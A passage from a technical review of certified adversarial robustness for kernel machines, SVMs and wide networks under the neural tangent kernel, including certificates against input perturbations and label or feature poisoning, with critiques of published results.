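For a linear head, ∇g is w and the formula gives the familiar margin divided by L_φ. For a curved head, the formula uses the gradient at only one point, even if g is much steeper elsewhere. Computing that gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

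The certificate does not work for class 2, where the score is negative. A guarantee there would have to limit how fast g can rise, but the tangent plane only limits how fast it can fall. For example, let φ(x) = x and g(x) = x² − 1 for a single number x. At x = 3, the formula gives 8/6 = 1.33, which is below the true distance of 2. At x = 0.1, dividing the absolute value of the score by the gradient would give 4.95, although the prediction changes after only 0.9.

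Pfrommer and colleagues argue that a guarantee for one class is often enough. A spammer tries to make spam look like ordinary email and gains nothing from the reverse, and the same is true of malware and financial fraud. The designer labels malicious inputs class 1 and accepts that class 2 has no guarantee. Shifting the decision threshold can make the certified radii of class 1 as large as one likes, but it lowers accuracy on class 2. To compare their method fairly with others, Pfrommer and colleagues set the threshold in their experiments so that both classes had the same accuracy.

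The tests covered the digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and malware files displayed as images. For ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the changes, the certified radii matched or beat those of every other method on all four datasets. On malware they were about a hundred times as large as those from randomized smoothing. Each pixel in that dataset is one byte of the file, so an ℓ1 radius of r covers any change to r bytes. An attacker can still get around this guarantee by reordering unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the radii were comparable to those of other methods but not the best.

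The certificates took 2 to 3 milliseconds each. Randomized smoothing took from 2 seconds to nearly 2 minutes, and α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius on a smaller network.

Requiring a convex score limits the shapes that the classifier can represent. If φ is the identity, the inputs in class 2 always form a convex set, meaning that any point between two of them is also in class 2. For example, the score |x₁| − 1 is convex and puts the interval from −1 to 1 in class 2, and the formula gives the exact radius of 2 at x₁ = 3. Certificates inside the interval would require the score 1 − |x₁|, which is not convex.

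A feature map can remove the obstacle. With φ(x) = (x₁, |x₁|), the score 1 − |x₁| is linear in the features. But the Lipschitz constant L_φ is then √2, so the certified radius at x₁ = 0 is 0.71, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 1. Bounding φ separately brings back the original loss because the bound includes changes in the first feature, x₁, which has zero weight in the head.

For cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues used a similar map, which subtracts the average colour from each pixel and appends the absolute values. They found that a convex function can in principle separate all the training images perfectly without this map, but training without it reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images.

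## Whether a perturbation of the features can stand in for a perturbation of the input

An attacker changes the input, and so can reach only the feature vectors of nearby inputs. If the attacker could instead choose any feature vector within a distance ε′ of φ(x), the worst attack on any classifier in the common form would be easy to find. The lowest score in this ball is the score at x minus ε′‖w‖, however complicated the feature map is. But many points in the ball may not correspond to any input. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of inputs lie on a sphere in a space of infinitely many dimensions, and almost no point of the ball is one of them.

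Training against the whole ball is safe if the ball contains every feature vector that the real attacker can reach. But it may reduce accuracy unnecessarily, because the classifier is also trained to resist changes that the attacker cannot make. Some researchers accept this loss in exchange for a problem they can solve exactly, while others approximate the real attack.

### The kernel theorem

Xu and colleagues, whose equivalence between regularisation and robustness covers linear support vector machines, also tried to connect the two kinds of perturbation for kernels. Their theorem is about kernels that depend only on distance, k(x, x′) = g(‖x − x′‖), where g decreases as the distance grows. By the earlier formula for feature distances, a perturbation of size at most ε then moves the features by at most

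ε′ = √(2g(0) − 2g(ε)).

The theorem states that the maximum of w·φ(x + δ) over all perturbations δ of size ε equals the maximum of w·v over all vectors v in the ball of radius ε′. The second maximum is at least as high as the first, because the ball contains φ(x + δ) for every allowed δ. The proof that it is no higher relies on the assumption that the feature vectors of inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space.

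Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu*, refuted the equality with a short counterexample. Take a Gaussian kernel and let w = φ(x). Every feature vector has length 1, so the largest value of w·φ over all inputs is 1, reached at x. But the ball also contains (1 + ε′)φ(x), where the value is 1 + ε′. For h = 1 and ε = 1, ε′ is 0.89, so the maximum over the ball is 1.89. The proof assumes that feature vectors come close to every point of the space, which is impossible when they all lie on a sphere. They add that no other result in the original paper depends on this theorem.

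Only the upper bound still holds, but it is the one a defender needs. Xu and colleagues also prove a similar bound for kernels that depend on more than distance, as long as nearby inputs have nearby features. They show why this condition matters with a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Under this kernel, even the smallest change to an input moves its features by √2, so resisting small feature perturbations gives no protection against small input perturbations.

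### Training a support vector machine against the ball

Wu and colleagues restate the theorem as an inequality, so the counterexample does not affect their method. They compute ε′ from the input budget and put the penalty ε′‖w‖ inside the hinge loss, which keeps the training problem convex.

To make training fast, each step uses randomly chosen training examples and random features in place of the exact kernel. Whenever an example's loss is positive, the step shrinks all the existing coefficients by the factor

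1 − γ(1 + ε′C/‖w‖),

where γ is the step size and C is the weight of the loss. Without the adversarial term the factor would be 1 − γ. Training against the ball is therefore a kind of weight shrinkage that stops once an example is far enough from the boundary.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on two pairs of classes. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD takes ten, and both limit the perturbation to 8/255. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and ZOO uses only the classifier's outputs.

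| Classes | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 75.7% | 65.1% | 63.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Cars and trucks (CIFAR-10) | Feature ball | 75.2% | 74.7% | 66.4% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| Digits 0 and 4 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Digits 0 and 4 | Feature ball | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

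The method barely reduces ordinary accuracy, and training on cars and trucks took 19 minutes instead of 18. The gains in robustness are less clear. On cars and trucks, it raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points against the one-step attack but only 3.1 against PGD, and the accuracies under C&W are close to the 50% that guessing would achieve.

The experiments also do not match the theory exactly. The formula for ε′ assumes an ℓ2 budget, but FGSM and PGD usually limit each pixel separately, which allows much larger ℓ2 distances. The formula also assumes an exact kernel, so it holds only approximately for the classifiers, which used 1,024 random features.

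### Kernel regression with perturbed features

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the same idea to regression, where the model predicts a number y instead of a class. Let f(x) = w·φ(x) be the prediction. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average over the training set of

max over allowed δ of (y − f(x + δ))².

Finding the worst δ is hard because f is nonlinear in the input. The feature-perturbed version replaces f(x + δ) by w·(φ(x) + d), where d is any vector of length at most ε′. (The paper writes δ for ε′ and ‖f‖ for ‖w‖.)

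If every allowed input perturbation δ moves the features by at most ε′, then each difference φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is one of the allowed vectors d. The maximum over d covers all these differences and many other vectors, so it is at least as large as the maximum over δ. This holds for every w, so a low feature-perturbed loss guarantees a low loss under the input attack.

The maximum also has an exact formula. The product w·d can take any value between −ε′‖w‖ and ε′‖w‖, and the worst choice pushes the prediction further from y. The loss is therefore

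(|y − f(x)| + ε′‖w‖)².

Ridge regression instead minimises the average of (y − f(x))² plus λ‖w‖². The new loss expands into both of these terms plus a product of the error and ‖w‖, so the penalty on ‖w‖ grows when the model fits badly.

This product prevents a direct solution, but an identity removes it. For positive a and b,

(a + b)² = min over η between 0 and 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

and the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, η is 0.75 and the two terms are 12 and 4, which add up to 16. For fixed values of η, one per training example, the whole problem is a weighted ridge regression with a known solution. The algorithm alternates between solving it and updating η. If r_i is the current error on example i, the next regression gives that example the weight 1 + ε′‖w‖/r_i and sets λ to the average of ε′²(1 + r_i/(ε′‖w‖)). A small added constant prevents division by zero. Each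 round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, and a few rounds are usually enough.

The method is also useful when there is no attacker. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if ε′ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, a bound on the prediction error shrinks at the same rate. Ridge regression gets an equally good bound only if the user chooses λ using the noise level, which is usually unknown. For robustness, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend keeping ε′ fixed.

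### How well it resisted input attacks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from eight measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
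| Ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature ball, ε′ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature ball, ε′ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature ball, ε′ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against feature perturbations protected the model from input attacks better than training against input attacks did. The same was true on the other four datasets for the ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, when ε′ was proportional to 1/√n. On a dataset about crime in US communities, for example, R² under that attack was 0.44 after training against feature perturbations and 0.21 after either kind of training against input attacks.

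This surprising result probably reflects a weak baseline. Training on input perturbations directly minimises the loss that the test measures, so it should have clearly beaten ridge regression if it had worked well, but the two scored almost the same. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-perturbed problem is easier to optimise, which fits these scores. The size of the training perturbations is also uncertain, since it is listed as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the results table.

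The comparison with ridge regression has a different weakness. It used a λ chosen by cross-validation, apparently for accuracy on unperturbed data. A larger λ would also have shortened w, and might have given similar robustness with a similar loss of accuracy.

### Which input perturbations the ball covers

To use the guarantee, one has to convert ε′ into a distance between inputs. For the Gaussian kernel in the form exp(−γr²), with γ = 1/2h², the features of two inputs at distance r are within ε′ of each other when

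2 − 2exp(−γr²) ≤ ε′².

Solving for r gives the radius that the ball covers:

r = √( (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − ε′²)) ).

The table of radii in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper has 2 − ε′ where it should have 2 − ε′². The error comes from the appendix, which uses the formula for the squared feature distance as the distance itself. When ε′ is below 1, the printed radius is too large. With h = 1 and ε′ = 0.1, the feature-space ball covers input perturbations up to 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.32. At an input distance of 0.32, the features have moved by 0.316, more than three times what the ball allows. A user who relied on the table would therefore train with too small a ball. The proof that the feature-perturbed loss is an upper bound still holds because it does not use these radii.

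The table's entry for polynomial kernels fails for another reason. A guarantee requires every perturbation shorter than the printed radius to be inside the feature ball, but the appendix proves the converse. For the kernel (1 + xx′)² with a one-dimensional input, x = 0 and ε′ = 0.1, the printed radius is 0.39, but the ball covers perturbations only up to 0.07.

The covered radius depends strongly on the kernel. For the exponential kernel exp(−γr), the corrected radius is (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − ε′²)), without the square root. With γ = 1 and ε′ = 0.1, this is 0.005. When the input moves a small distance r, the features move by roughly √(2γr), so the feature map has no finite Lipschitz constant, and covering even a tiny input perturbation requires a comparatively large ball in feature space.

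### The case against feature balls

Yadav and colleagues object that feature balls are often "over-conservative" and that training against them is not adversarial training in the input space. The Gaussian kernel supports the first objection. The features of two inputs are always less than √2 apart. If balls of equal radius around two examples from different classes lie on the correct sides of a hyperplane, they cannot overlap, so their radius must be less than √2/2, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an input radius of 0.76h. No choice of w and b can certify examples of both classes beyond that input radius with a feature ball, even if the classes are much further apart in the input space.

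Realistic budgets can exceed this limit. Yadav and colleagues adversarially trained Gaussian kernel machines with h = 2 on three datasets of 784-pixel images. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 for Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 for KMNIST (Japanese characters) and 24/255 for QMNIST (handwritten digits). Changing every pixel by these amounts gives ℓ2 distances of 0.88, 1.76 and 2.64. The limit for h = 2 is 1.52, so no classifier with this kernel could withstand the whole feature ball on KMNIST or QMNIST.

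Their alternative approximates the input attack using the gradient of the score. A small perturbation δ changes the score by about ∇f(x)·δ. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, this product is at most the budget times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. The loss then rises by about this amount times the absolute slope of the loss. With the logistic loss the slope is 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the score times the label. This depends on f, so the product of slope and gradient is not convex. Yadav and colleagues replace the slope by its upper limit of 1 and minimise

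Σ [ ln(1 + e^(−s_i)) + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This problem is convex because the gradient at a fixed input is a linear function of w. But the replacement moves the penalty outside the loss, so confident predictions no longer reduce it. At s = 4 the true slope is 0.018, so the penalty is about 56 times too large. Approximating the score instead of the loss would avoid this. It would give the loss ln(1 + exp(−s_i + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁)), which is also convex and never exceeds the version with the penalty outside. For a linear classifier, this loss equals the exact adversarial loss.

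### Why the solution contains gradients of the kernel

An ordinary kernel machine has one weight per training example (and one per class if there are several). With two classes, the best solution to the gradient-penalised problem has the form

f(x) = Σ [ α_i k(x, x_i) + β_i·∇k(x, x_i) ],

where ∇k is the gradient of the kernel with respect to its second argument and each β_i is a vector with as many entries as the input. The training problem depends on f only through its values and gradients at the training examples. Any part of w that affects neither would only increase ‖w‖, so the best solution leaves it out.

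The new terms let training adjust the slope at an example separately from the score. With one training example at x = 0 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the formula reduces to (α + βx)exp(−x²/2). The score at the example is α and the slope is β. Without the gradient term, the slope there would always be zero.

For a 784-pixel image, each training example has 785 coefficients instead of one. Instead of storing the huge matrix of kernel derivatives, the training algorithm keeps a perturbation for each example, moves it along the current gradient, clips every entry to between −ε and ε, and then adjusts α and β. With more than two classes, a more compact form of the solution saves memory but makes the problem nonconvex, and the algorithm solves it only approximately.

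Training is still slow, taking about 900 seconds for two classes, compared with 5 for an ordinary kernel machine, and about 24 hours for ten classes, compared with 30 seconds. The kernel also has to be twice differentiable, which excludes the exponential kernel. Yadav and colleagues report that the method made Gaussian kernel machines more robust under attack on all three datasets. But on Fashion-MNIST, the resulting model had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 they compared.

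### Why the gradient penalty is not a certificate

The gradient at x describes the score only very close to x. At a peak of the score, the gradient and therefore the penalty are zero, even if the peak is so narrow that a small perturbation changes the prediction. Yadav and colleagues describe their method as using an upper bound on the robust loss, but the bound holds only for the first-order approximation of that loss.

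For the Gaussian kernel machine from the earlier worked example, with score k(x, (0,0)) − k(x, (2,0)), the first-order approximation overestimates the distance from the origin to the boundary. At the origin the score is 0.865 and falls at a rate of 0.27, so the approximation gives a distance of 3.2, while the true distance is 1. For an ℓ2 budget of 1, the logistic loss plus the gradient penalty is 0.62, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.69.

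A bound on curvature can repair this. For a Gaussian kernel, the second derivative of the score along any straight line is at most √3‖w‖/h² in size. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r can therefore lower the score by at most

r‖∇f(x)‖ + (√3/2)‖w‖r²/h².

The next table compares this bound with the alternatives for the same kernel machine.

| Largest fall in the score at the origin | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
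|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.034 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Gradient alone | 0.027 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.038 | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Feature ball | 0.131 | 0.64 | 1.17 |

The feature ball never underestimates the worst-case effect of an input perturbation, but at the smallest budget it overestimates it almost four times. The gradient alone is closer at that budget, but it underestimates the effect in every column. Adding the curvature term to the gradient gives a safe bound that is tighter than the ball until the budget becomes large. This bound certifies a radius of 0.76 for this input, compared with 0.70 for the ball. The training problem also stays convex when the loss includes the curvature term, although neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues train with it.

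### An experiment that would compare them fairly

The published results don't show which approach is better, because Ribeiro and colleagues predict numbers, Yadav and colleagues predict classes, and the two groups use different data and budgets. A loose but sound bound is also less useful in training than in certification, since a user can train with an unproven approximation and then certify the finished classifier by another method.

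A fair test would train Gaussian kernel machines on the same pairs of image classes, with the same logistic loss and the same ℓ2 budget ε. One version would train on perturbations within a feature ball of radius √(2 − 2exp(−ε²/2h²)), so that an input's features stay in the ball exactly when the input moves by at most ε. The others would use the gradient penalty alone, the penalty with the curvature term, and training on input perturbations from a strong attack with many steps and restarts. Each version would get its own h and λ, chosen by accuracy under attack on validation data. The versions would be compared on ordinary accuracy, accuracy under the same strong attack, and certified accuracy from one certificate that applies to all the models.

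The most important comparison would be with an ordinary kernel machine whose λ was chosen in the same way. The feature ball affects training only through ‖w‖, which λ already penalises. If the ordinary machine did equally well, the main benefit of the feature ball would be a principled way to set the penalty. The gradient penalty uses information about each input that ‖w‖ does not contain, so it should help more than the feature ball at small budgets, where the ball is loosest.

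## Whether wide neural networks can inherit certificates from support vector machines

Training a kernel machine such as an SVM is a convex problem, so a short list of conditions describes the result exactly, whereas no such list exists for the weights of a trained neural network. But a network with extremely wide hidden layers can behave almost exactly like an SVM with a particular kernel, and several researchers have used this to certify the SVM and apply the certificate to the network. This works in the limit of infinite width, for a suitable training loss, but nobody has yet computed how wide a real network would have to be for the certificate to hold.

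### The gradient as a feature map

So far, a network's features have been the outputs of its last hidden layer. Another choice comes from expanding the network to first order in its parameters. Let θ be the list of all the parameters, θ₀ their random initial values and f(x; θ) the score. Then for small changes in θ,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to the parameters. Apart from the initial score, this is the common form with φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) and w = θ − θ₀.

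For example, take the one-unit network f(x) = a max(0, ux) with a = 0.5 and u = 2. At x = 1 the score is 1, and its derivatives are 2 with respect to a and 0.5 with respect to u, so φ(1) = (2, 0.5). If training raises both parameters by 0.1, the approximation gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.25, and the true score is 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26.

The derivative with respect to a last-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, so the gradient features include the initial last-layer features and add one feature for every earlier parameter. The form is exact with last-layer features, where training changes both φ and the head, but only approximate with gradient features, where φ stays fixed at initialisation and training changes only the head.

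The kernel of the gradient features is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j max(0, u_j·x),

it has two parts. The last-layer part is the average over units of max(0, u_j·x) max(0, u_j·x′). The hidden-layer part is x·x′ times the average of a_j² over all m units, counting only units that are on for both inputs. If all the parameters start as standard normal numbers, both averages settle down as m grows. For inputs of length 1 at an angle ϑ, the limits are

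(sin ϑ + (π − ϑ) cos ϑ)/2π and (π − ϑ) cos ϑ/2π.

Their sum is 1 when the inputs are identical and 0.16 when they are at right angles.

### When a wide network trains like a support vector machine

The approximation is useful only if it stays accurate throughout training. In the network above, each derivative is about 1/√m in size, so changing the score by 1 requires changing each of the m units' weights by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 units, weights of typical size 1 move by about 0.01, and the gradient features hardly change. Jacot and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel varies during training in a finite network but stays constant in the infinite-width limit. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the trained network's output then converges to that of the corresponding kernel method uniformly, meaning at every input at once.

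These results mostly concerned the squared loss. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, extended them to the hinge loss. They train with C times the sum of the hinge losses, plus half the squared length of the last layer's weights. With very small gradient steps, the score then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σ y_i k(x, x_i),

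where the sum covers the training examples with y_i f(x_i) < 1. The penalty produces the term −f(x) and the hinge loss produces the sum. An SVM that learns by gradient descent follows the same equation, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the two converge to the same classifier if k stays constant.

However, this penalty makes k change during training. To produce the term −f(x), it must shrink every last-layer weight a_j in proportion to e^(−t), apart from changes of order 1/√m due to the data. The hidden-layer part of the kernel contains a_j², so it shrinks as e^(−2t). By t = 3 only 0.25% of this part remains, and the network approaches an SVM with the last-layer kernel instead. The same happens in deeper networks, because every hidden-layer derivative contains the last layer's weights as a factor.

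Penalising ½‖θ − θ₀‖² instead avoids the problem, because this is the SVM's penalty on the head w = θ − θ₀. The two classifiers then agree in the limit if the initial score is zero. The certificates below are valid for an SVM with any kernel, so they also apply to wide networks trained with this penalty. The original penalty does little harm in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, because both parts of that network's kernel equal x·x′. Losing one part only halves the kernel, which has the same effect as changing C.

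### Certifying against wrong labels

Data poisoning attacks change the training data to make the trained model err. They are harder to certify against than perturbed inputs, because each change to the data produces a different classifier. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can flip up to r training labels.

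Write the SVM's score as Σ y_i α_i k(x_i, x), where α_i is between 0 and C and the label supplies the sign. Let s_i = y_i f(x_i). The α_i solve the training problem exactly when every training example meets one of these conditions:

- α_i = 0 and s_i ≥ 1
- 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and s_i = 1
- α_i = C and s_i ≤ 1

The certifier can therefore combine training and prediction in a single optimisation problem, with both the labels and the α_i as unknowns. It minimises the test input's score, multiplied by the sign of the original score, over all labellings with at most r flips and all α_i that meet the conditions. If the minimum is positive, no attack that flips at most r labels changes the prediction.

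The problem still contains products of unknowns, such as a label ỹ_i times α_i. Since ỹ_i is either 1 or −1, linear constraints can express the product exactly. Introduce a variable z_i and require

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i.

z_i must equal α_i if ỹ_i = 1 and −α_i if ỹ_i = −1. This gives a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training label, one for the label and two to select the condition. The program is exact, so if its minimum is negative, the solution includes a set of label flips that changes the SVM's prediction.

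The time needed to solve the program can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so Sabanayagam and colleagues chose tasks with few labels. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and most of these networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six classes, they used 20 labels per class, or 120 in total. The table gives certified accuracy for three graph networks. GCN is a standard design, SGC is GCN without nonlinear activations, and Skip-PC adds the input features back at each layer.

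| Network | No flips | 1 flip | 2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0% | 10.7% | 0% |
| SGC | 65.3% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GCN Skip-PC | 66.7% | 20.3% | 0.7% |

Because the certificate is exact, these low numbers mean the SVMs really are fragile. For most nodes that the GCN's kernel classifies correctly, one wrong label out of 120 can change the prediction.

The figures in the table assume that the attacker can choose different flips for each test node. A real attacker poisons the training set only once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also compute how many predictions a single set of flips can change. On a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML with 20 labels, four flips were enough to change any individual prediction by any of the graph networks, but no single set of four could change more than 56.4% of the GCN's predictions on a sample of 50 nodes. The share of predictions guaranteed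 to stay the same under any single set of flips fell only from 46.8% with three flips to 41.6% with six, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not explain why it fell so little.

Certifying one node on the two-class graphs took seconds to minutes. Certifying a whole sample took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally three days. With all seven classes of Cora-ML, the exact program was too slow even for single nodes.

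### Certifying against altered features

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use the same approach for an attacker who changes the features of training nodes instead of their labels. The labels are now fixed but the kernel values are unknown. The method first bounds each kernel value separately. If the attacker can change every coordinate of x_i and x_j by δ, their dot product changes by at most

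δ‖x_i‖₁ + δ‖x_j‖₁ + δ²d,

where d is the number of coordinates. The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of ℓ∞. The method carries these bounds through the formula for the tangent kernel and lets each product of α_j and a kernel value take any value that the bounds allow.

This makes the certificate valid but no longer exact, because the bounds ignore how the kernel values depend on each other. The bounds also widen quickly as δ grows. Gosch and colleagues used text features with 384 coordinates for Cora-ML. For two inputs of length 1 spread evenly over that many coordinates, δ = 0.01 can change the dot product by 0.43. Their certificates agreed closely with attacks for small budgets but not for larger ones.

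Gosch and colleagues tested citation and Wikipedia graphs with 10 or 20 labels per class, as well as synthetic graphs of 200 nodes with 80 labels. The attacker controlled between 1% and 100% of either the labelled or the unlabelled nodes. Some predictions remained certified even when the attacker could perturb every labelled node. Certificates that allow arbitrary changes to the controlled nodes can guarantee nothing in that case. Graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignores the links, but they caution that how tight the bounds are can affect comparisons between architectures. They suspect SGC did well partly because its bounds are tighter.

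### Scaling up to CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, make exact certification against label flips fast by choosing a very small C. If

C Σ_j |k(x_i, x_j)| ≤ 1 for every training example i,

then no labelling can push any s_i above 1, so setting every α_i to C is always optimal. The labels no longer affect the α_i, and the prediction is the sign of Σ y_i k(x_i, x).

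The best attack is then to flip the labels with the largest contributions. Suppose that five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 to a positive score of 2.0. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution, so flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the score to 0.2, and also flipping the second largest lowers it to −1.0. The prediction is certified against one flip but not two. Sorting the contributions takes little time even for 50,000 examples, and a similar method handles many classes.

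On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify some test images against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's 2021 method could certify none beyond 500. It splits the training data among many classifiers and takes a majority vote, so each flipped label can affect only one vote. Levine and Feizi assume that one flip is always enough to change that vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead estimate how many flips it takes to make each classifier vote for a given class. With many classes the exact number is too hard to compute, so they use lower and upper bounds, which nearly coincide in their experiments. In one experiment with kernel regression on CIFAR-10, splitting the data among 1,000 classifiers instead of 10 lowered the median guarantee from 219 flips to 173.

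The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about deep learning, however. The network has one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, so without biases its tangent kernel is 2x·x′ and the classifier is a linear SVM. Mohgaonkar and colleagues took its input features from a pretrained network, SimCLR, which had learned from images without labels. With such a small C, the SVM also does almost no optimisation. It adds up the feature vectors of each class, much like Hofmann and colleagues' classifier, which compares class averages. The design is still useful against label flips, because flipped labels cannot affect SimCLR. An attacker who alters the images could affect it, and the certificate does not cover that.

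### From infinite width to a real network

All the results for graph networks come from SVMs with the infinite-width kernel. Sabanayagam et al. and Gosch et al. cite a bound on the difference between the SVM's score and that of a network whose narrowest layer has m units. With a probability that approaches 1 as m grows, the difference is at most a constant times ln m/√m. The factor ln m/√m is 0.22 for 1,000 units, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million.

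If the constant were known, the certificate could allow for the difference as Murray allows for rounding errors, by requiring the lowest score to exceed the bound. In the example with five contributions, the score after one flip is 0.2C, so a difference larger than that would invalidate the certificate. But Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that the bound cannot be computed directly, because the literature on tangent kernels leaves the constants unspecified. The constants could be large. The bound grows with R^(3L+1), where R is how far the parameters may move during training and L is the number of hidden layers. With four hidden layers, doubling R multiplies the bound by 8,192. The derivation also assumes a smooth activation function, but most of the networks in the experiments use ReLUs.

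This approach therefore does not yet give a finite network a numerical guarantee. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify finite networks differently, by bounding how far poisoned data can move the parameters during training. With only 20 labels, an experiment could at least look for failures by training finite networks of increasing width on the worst labels that the program finds within the certified budget, and counting how many certified predictions change.

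The tangent kernel describes networks whose features barely change during training, whereas deep networks are useful largely because they learn their features. This is the larger difference between the theory and practice, and making networks wider would not remove it. Yadav and colleagues therefore say that kernel machines approximate neural networks only "in certain regimes".

### Perturbing the test input

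The same equivalence can provide certificates against changes to the test input. Chen and colleagues point out that older verifiers give useless results for very wide networks. Interval arithmetic, for example, lets each of the m hidden units take its own worst value. Each unit can then change the score by about ε/√m, for a total of about ε√m, so the certified radius shrinks as 1/√m. A certificate based on the kernel avoids this by averaging over the units before bounding the score. Chen and colleagues obtain nontrivial certificates for infinitely wide networks this way, and report that regularised training makes those networks more robust than the unregularised kernel regression of earlier work.

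The report's basic certificate, the feature-space margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of φ, does not work here because φ has no finite Lipschitz constant. For the ReLU network above, two inputs of length 1 have tangent features 0.057 apart when the angle between them is 0.01 radians, and 0.0056 apart when it is 0.0001 radians. The ratio of feature distance to input distance grows without limit as the angle shrinks. The hidden-layer part of the kernel causes this, because units switch on and off as the input turns. The last-layer features do not have this problem, since for inputs of length 1 they move at most about 0.71 times as far as the inputs do.

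The exact displacement of the features still gives a certificate. Suppose an SVM with this tangent kernel is trained on two points, (1, 0) in class +1 and (0, 1) in class −1. Its boundary is at 45 degrees, an ℓ2 distance of 0.71 from (1, 0). The feature-space margin at (1, 0) is 0.65, and the features move that far when the input turns by 31 degrees. The length of the input does not affect the prediction, so the certified ℓ2 radius is sin 31°, or 0.52.

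Gosch and colleagues' program also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses the gradient of the tangent kernel with respect to the input to approximate how a perturbation changes the kernel values. Like Yadav and colleagues' gradient penalty, this approximation proves nothing about perturbations of a fixed size.

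Adversarial training is another reason to doubt that robustness results for a fixed kernel apply to ordinary networks. In the infinite-width tangent-kernel limit, the features are fixed, so adversarial training could change only the head. In Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarially training only the head gave far less robustness than adversarially training only the features. The experiment used last-layer features, and a head on the much larger set of tangent features might do better, but the result suggests that adversarial training works mainly by changing the features.

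## Whether some classes of model are more robust than others

Very wide neural networks can be nearly equivalent to kernel machines, so neither class can be more robust than the other in every case. Typical trained models from the two classes may still differ in robustness. Theory gives upper limits on robustness for the simplest classes, but most of the evidence on kernel machines and ordinary neural networks comes from attacks.

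### An upper limit for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, asked how robust an accurate classifier of a given class can be, regardless of how it was trained. They measure robustness by ρ, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose two classes are equally common and have average inputs μ₊ and μ₋. For any linear classifier that doesn't give every input the same label,

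ρ ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ + 4MR,

where R is the error rate and M is the largest length an input can have. The distance between the averages is the "distinguishability" of the classes.

The proof averages the distance from each input to the boundary. For a correctly classified input x with label y, this distance is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖. If there are no errors, averaging over both classes cancels b and leaves w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2‖w‖), which is at most half the distance between the class averages. For a misclassified input, the formula gives the negative of its distance, so correcting the sign adds twice that distance, which is at most 4M.

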